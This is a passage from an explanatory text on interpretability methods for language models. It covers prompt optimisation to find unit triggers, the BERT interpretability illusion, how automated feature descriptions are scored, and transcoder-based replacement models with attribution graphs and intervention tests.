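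Here $f(t)$ is the activation for a prompt $t$ of $n$ tokens, and $p$ is the probability the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. The prompt's cross-entropy is the average of $-\log p$ over its tokens, and its perplexity is $e$ raised to the cross-entropy. A perplexity of 100 means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 100 equally likely ones.

In one test, the researchers looked for prompts after which Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion weights, would continue with "dog". They maximised the lead of the "dog" logit over its strongest rival and rejected prompts that contained "dog", because the search otherwise often just repeated the word. The formula gives these scores for three of their results:

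| Prompt | Lead of "dog" | Perplexity | Score, $\lambda=0.1$ | Score, $\lambda=1$ | Score, $\lambda=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish beginning "canine reading Bh triv" | 4.62 | 18,840 | 3.6 | −5.2 | −93.8 |
| "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" | 3.24 | 208 | 2.7 | −2.1 | −50.1 |
| "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" | 0.97 | 91 | 0.5 | −3.5 | −44.1 |

Each value of $\lambda$ favours a different prompt, and the best value varies from unit to unit. The program, called Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), therefore works with eight values at once:

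1. Start with eight prompts of 12 random tokens.
2. For each prompt, calculate the gradient for every possible token at every position, and shortlist the 512 most promising tokens for each position.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt, each with one token replaced by a token from the shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 256 copies and keep the best one for each $\lambda$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, discard all the prompts but one, which helps the search to leave local peaks.

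One run of the search takes about 200 seconds on one graphics processor. Thompson and colleagues ran it 60 times for one unit, and the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Almost all prompts with activations above 5 contained phrases such as "for example" or "i.e.". The search also found misspellings such as "exmaple", and odd combinations such as "ie example, if", which would be very hard to find in ordinary text. At activations below 5, the unit responded to many other things.

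They then tried 50 random directions in each of seven layers. With no limit on perplexity, the search reached higher activations than the best text in a scan of 100 million tokens. When they counted only prompts about as fluent as ordinary text, the scan did slightly better. The search is therefore most useful for finding unusual triggers.

More recent results cast doubt on the fluency penalty. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, tested four methods on 486 sparse autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. Their own method, which builds prompts from the model's likely continuations and then improves them by replacing tokens, reached a higher activation than EPO on 78.6% of the features. Even GCG, which has no fluency penalty, did so on 63.2%, though it had the advantage of improving six prompts independently.

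Three people also rated how clearly the prompts showed each feature's known pattern. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG made no significant difference to the ratings. GCG prompts with higher activations tended to get better ratings (a correlation of 0.65), whereas with images, very high activations often came from static. Text may differ because even a random token is a readable fragment, unlike a random pixel. However, the raters had already seen a description of each feature and its dataset examples, so they only had to recognise a pattern, which is easier than discovering one.

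### Dataset examples and the BERT illusion

Most researchers start with dataset examples, mainly because searching takes so long. Cardoso and colleagues needed 80 seconds per feature, and at that rate a single processor would take about 15 days to cover the 16,000 features of one layer. One pass through a large collection of text finds the top examples for all of them. Searching takes less time when only a few units matter. People can't read examples for thousands of features, so a language model usually reads them and writes a short description of each feature.

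These descriptions depend on which collection of text the examples come from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied unit 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. The Quora questions that activated the unit most were about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences were about events on particular dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A confident description based on only one of these collections could have failed on the other two.

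The researchers checked how common this was, using four collections with about 625,000 sentences in total. Two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sets were top examples or random choices. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for units, 82% for random directions and only 14% of the random sets. Since random directions produced patterns about as often as units did, a clear pattern in the top examples is weak evidence that a unit has a meaning. On average, each unit also had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

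Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Suppose two numbers describe each sentence and a unit responds only to the first. In a collection of questions, those about songs lie near $(3, 5)$ and the others near $(1, 5)$. In an encyclopedia, sentences with dates lie near $(3,-5)$ and the others near $(1,-5)$. The unit's top examples are all about songs in the question collection and all contain dates in the encyclopedia, although it detects neither songs nor dates. This happens because similar sentences lie close together and each collection occupies its own region. The researchers found both conditions in BERT, and they recommend checking every interpretation on several datasets.

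### Scoring machine-written descriptions

A good description of a unit should let a reader predict its activations without having seen them. In simulation scoring, a language model reads the description and predicts the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. In detection scoring, the model only judges whether a passage contains what the description mentions. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), detection scoring and open models together cut the cost by a factor of about 150. In fuzzing, the model judges whether marked tokens in a passage fit the description.

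In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that some of these tests are easy to pass without the description. On a public website that stores fuzzing results, most passages in which a feature was active had been cut so that its strongest activation fell on the middle token. Chen tried a rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. Over 500 features of GPT-2 small, the rule scored 0.979, while the language models that had read the descriptions scored 0.838 and guessing would score 0.5.

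The website had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. A rule that only counted marks, ignoring their exact positions, scored 0.969. This does not prove that the language models used such shortcuts. In the few cases where the middle-token rule was wrong, the models rarely made the same mistake. But a high score alone can't show that a description is good.

Chen addresses this by cutting passages at random points and repeating the test with descriptions shuffled between features. In simulation scoring on these passages, one commercial model reached a correlation of 0.331 when given the right descriptions and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. The descriptions therefore contained real information, but the predictions were far from exact.

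### Students for one narrow task

A decision tree with 100 leaves can predict at most 100 different next tokens. A language model can predict any of tens of thousands, and its prediction can depend on any combination of earlier tokens. A tree large enough to match its predictions across all kinds of text would be far too large to read.

A student can be small if it only has to imitate the model on one task. Suppose a lender puts each applicant's income and debt into a fixed prompt and asks a language model to answer "grant" or "refuse". An auditor can collect the model's answers for thousands of realistic pairs of income and debt, then train a tree to predict the answer from those two numbers. The tree describes the model's behaviour only for that prompt, so the auditor would have to measure fidelity again if the lender changed the wording or added a letter from the applicant.

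Some tasks have few enough inputs to test them all. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, adds two numbers from 0 to 99, a task with only 10,000 possible problems. A student that simply added the two numbers would have perfect fidelity on every problem the model answers correctly, but it would not explain how the model gets its answers.

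### How a replacement model is trained

A replacement model imitates the original's internal steps as well as its outputs. Language models alternate between attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and MLPs, which are blocks of ordinary units that process the information at each position. To build a replacement model, researchers keep the attention and train a substitute for the MLPs, called a transcoder. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activations from those same activations, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Training a transcoder is therefore a form of distillation, with the MLPs as the teacher.

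Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

1. Run the original model on a large amount of text and record the input $x^\ell$ and output $y^\ell$ of the MLP in every layer $\ell$.
2. Multiply each input by a table of weights and set every result below a learned threshold to zero. The remaining numbers are the activations $a^\ell$ of the layer's features.
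3. Predict each MLP's output by adding up the contributions of the features from its own and earlier layers:

$$\hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{k\le \ell}W^{k\to \ell}a^{k}$$

4. Adjust the weights to reduce the total squared difference between $\hat y^\ell$ and $y^\ell$, plus a penalty that grows with the number and strength of active features.

The penalty keeps most features at zero, so a reader has to consider only a small fraction of them at a time. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%.

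### How often the next token matches

Ameisen and colleagues also built a replacement for a smaller model with 18 layers. The best version predicted the same next token as the original for 50% of test prompts. This is far above chance given the number of possible tokens, and agreement on ordinary text may be higher, because they excluded prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident. Still, the student disagreed with its teacher on half of these prompts, which makes it a poor substitute. Part of the difficulty is that each layer receives the imperfect outputs of earlier layers, so errors build up.

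Agreement also depends heavily on the prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion weights, but on a small set of prompts for the paper's own tasks. That may be enough for studying those tasks, but it can't show that replacement models in general have improved from 50% to 98.7%.

### How the remaining error is handled

To study a particular prompt, researchers add back the part of each MLP's output that the features don't reproduce. For example, if an MLP outputs 10 and the active features contribute 6 and 3, they add an error term of 1. They do this at every layer and token, and reuse the original model's attention patterns. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt, but this isn't evidence of fidelity because the correction guarantees it.

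The next step is to draw an attribution graph, in which lines show how strongly the input tokens, features and error terms affect one another and the final answer. Nobody can interpret the error terms, so the graph explains only the influence that doesn't pass through them. The replacement score is the share of influence that runs from the prompt to the answer through features alone. Suppose 60% of the influence on the answer comes from a feature and 40% from an error term, and the feature gets 75% of its input from the prompt and 25% from another error term. The replacement score is then $0.6\times0.75=45\%$.

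*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) describes a transcoder for Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. Earlier methods either allowed a fixed number of active features per layer or controlled the number only indirectly. This transcoder keeps the 360 strongest features at each token across all layers, so the layers that are hardest to reconstruct can have more. The average replacement score was 0.617, compared with 0.577 when every layer had ten features. About 38% of the influence therefore still passed through error terms.

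The transcoder left 27% of the variation in the MLP outputs unexplained, and doubling the number of features reduced this share by about a tenth. If that trend continued, lowering it to 10% would take about 500 times as many features, so adding features alone is unlikely to solve the problem soon.

Errors can also concentrate in the cases that matter most. When Ameisen and colleagues examined a deliberately misspelled request for malware, almost everything at the misspelled words was error, so the graph could not show why the model refused. As with the simplified networks that Friedman and colleagues tested, good agreement on familiar text did not extend to unusual text.

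### Testing by intervention

A transcoder's features correspond to directions in the original model, so researchers can change a feature in that model and check whether the effects match the graph. They can't run this test with an ordinary student, because its parts have no counterparts in the teacher.

In the graph for $36+59$, Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to work out the last digit and the approximate size of the sum along separate paths. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activations of the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The last digit changed as though the model had added 9 and 9, while the tens digit stayed the same, which supports the idea of separate paths. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91, so the account is not exact.

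Across many features, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but got much worse over several layers. The case studies were also fairly lenient tests, because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features and chose the layers where the effect was largest.

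An attribution graph is a local explanation because it covers only one prompt. The transcoder also has fixed weights between features that apply to every prompt, but most of these are hard to interpret. Many link features that are never active together. When Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features active during addition, most of the connections made sense. They could also plot each feature's activation for all 10,000 addition problems, which exposed mistakes in their earlier labels. From dataset examples, they had taken one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

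Attention remains a major gap in these graphs. When the model answers a multiple-choice question, the graph can show that it picked B because something marked B as correct, but not how the model worked that out. OpenMOSS, a research group, has since built replacement models that also make attention readable, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, can now draw graphs of these models.

### Do the features belong to the original model?

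A transcoder can match the outputs of a model's MLPs but compute them through different steps. For a prompt about Copenhagen, transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a seven-step chain of similar features activating one another. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues accept that this makes the graph easier to read but may hide steps that the original model takes.

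In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski asked in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* whether transcoders are needed at all. They kept only the most active units in each MLP and trained a simple linear correction for the output. This method matched the original model's next-token probabilities more closely than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the MLP outputs less well. Training the correction partly on next-token probabilities may have helped, but the result shows that better reconstruction does not always mean better imitation of the model's behaviour.

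They also found that many transcoder features nearly copy a single unit. In the later layers of several models, these made up more than half of all feature activations. To see which features were reliable, they trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Even with a million features, only about 22,000 appeared in both, and roughly half of those were near-copies of units. Like the unstable branches of a decision tree, features found in only one transcoder may reflect the student more than the network.

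Transcoders still have some advantages over single units. For 76% of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a transcoder feature whose strongest example contained the phrase. They almost never found a single unit whose strongest example did. They are unsure whether the original model represents such phrases separately or the transcoder learned to separate them.
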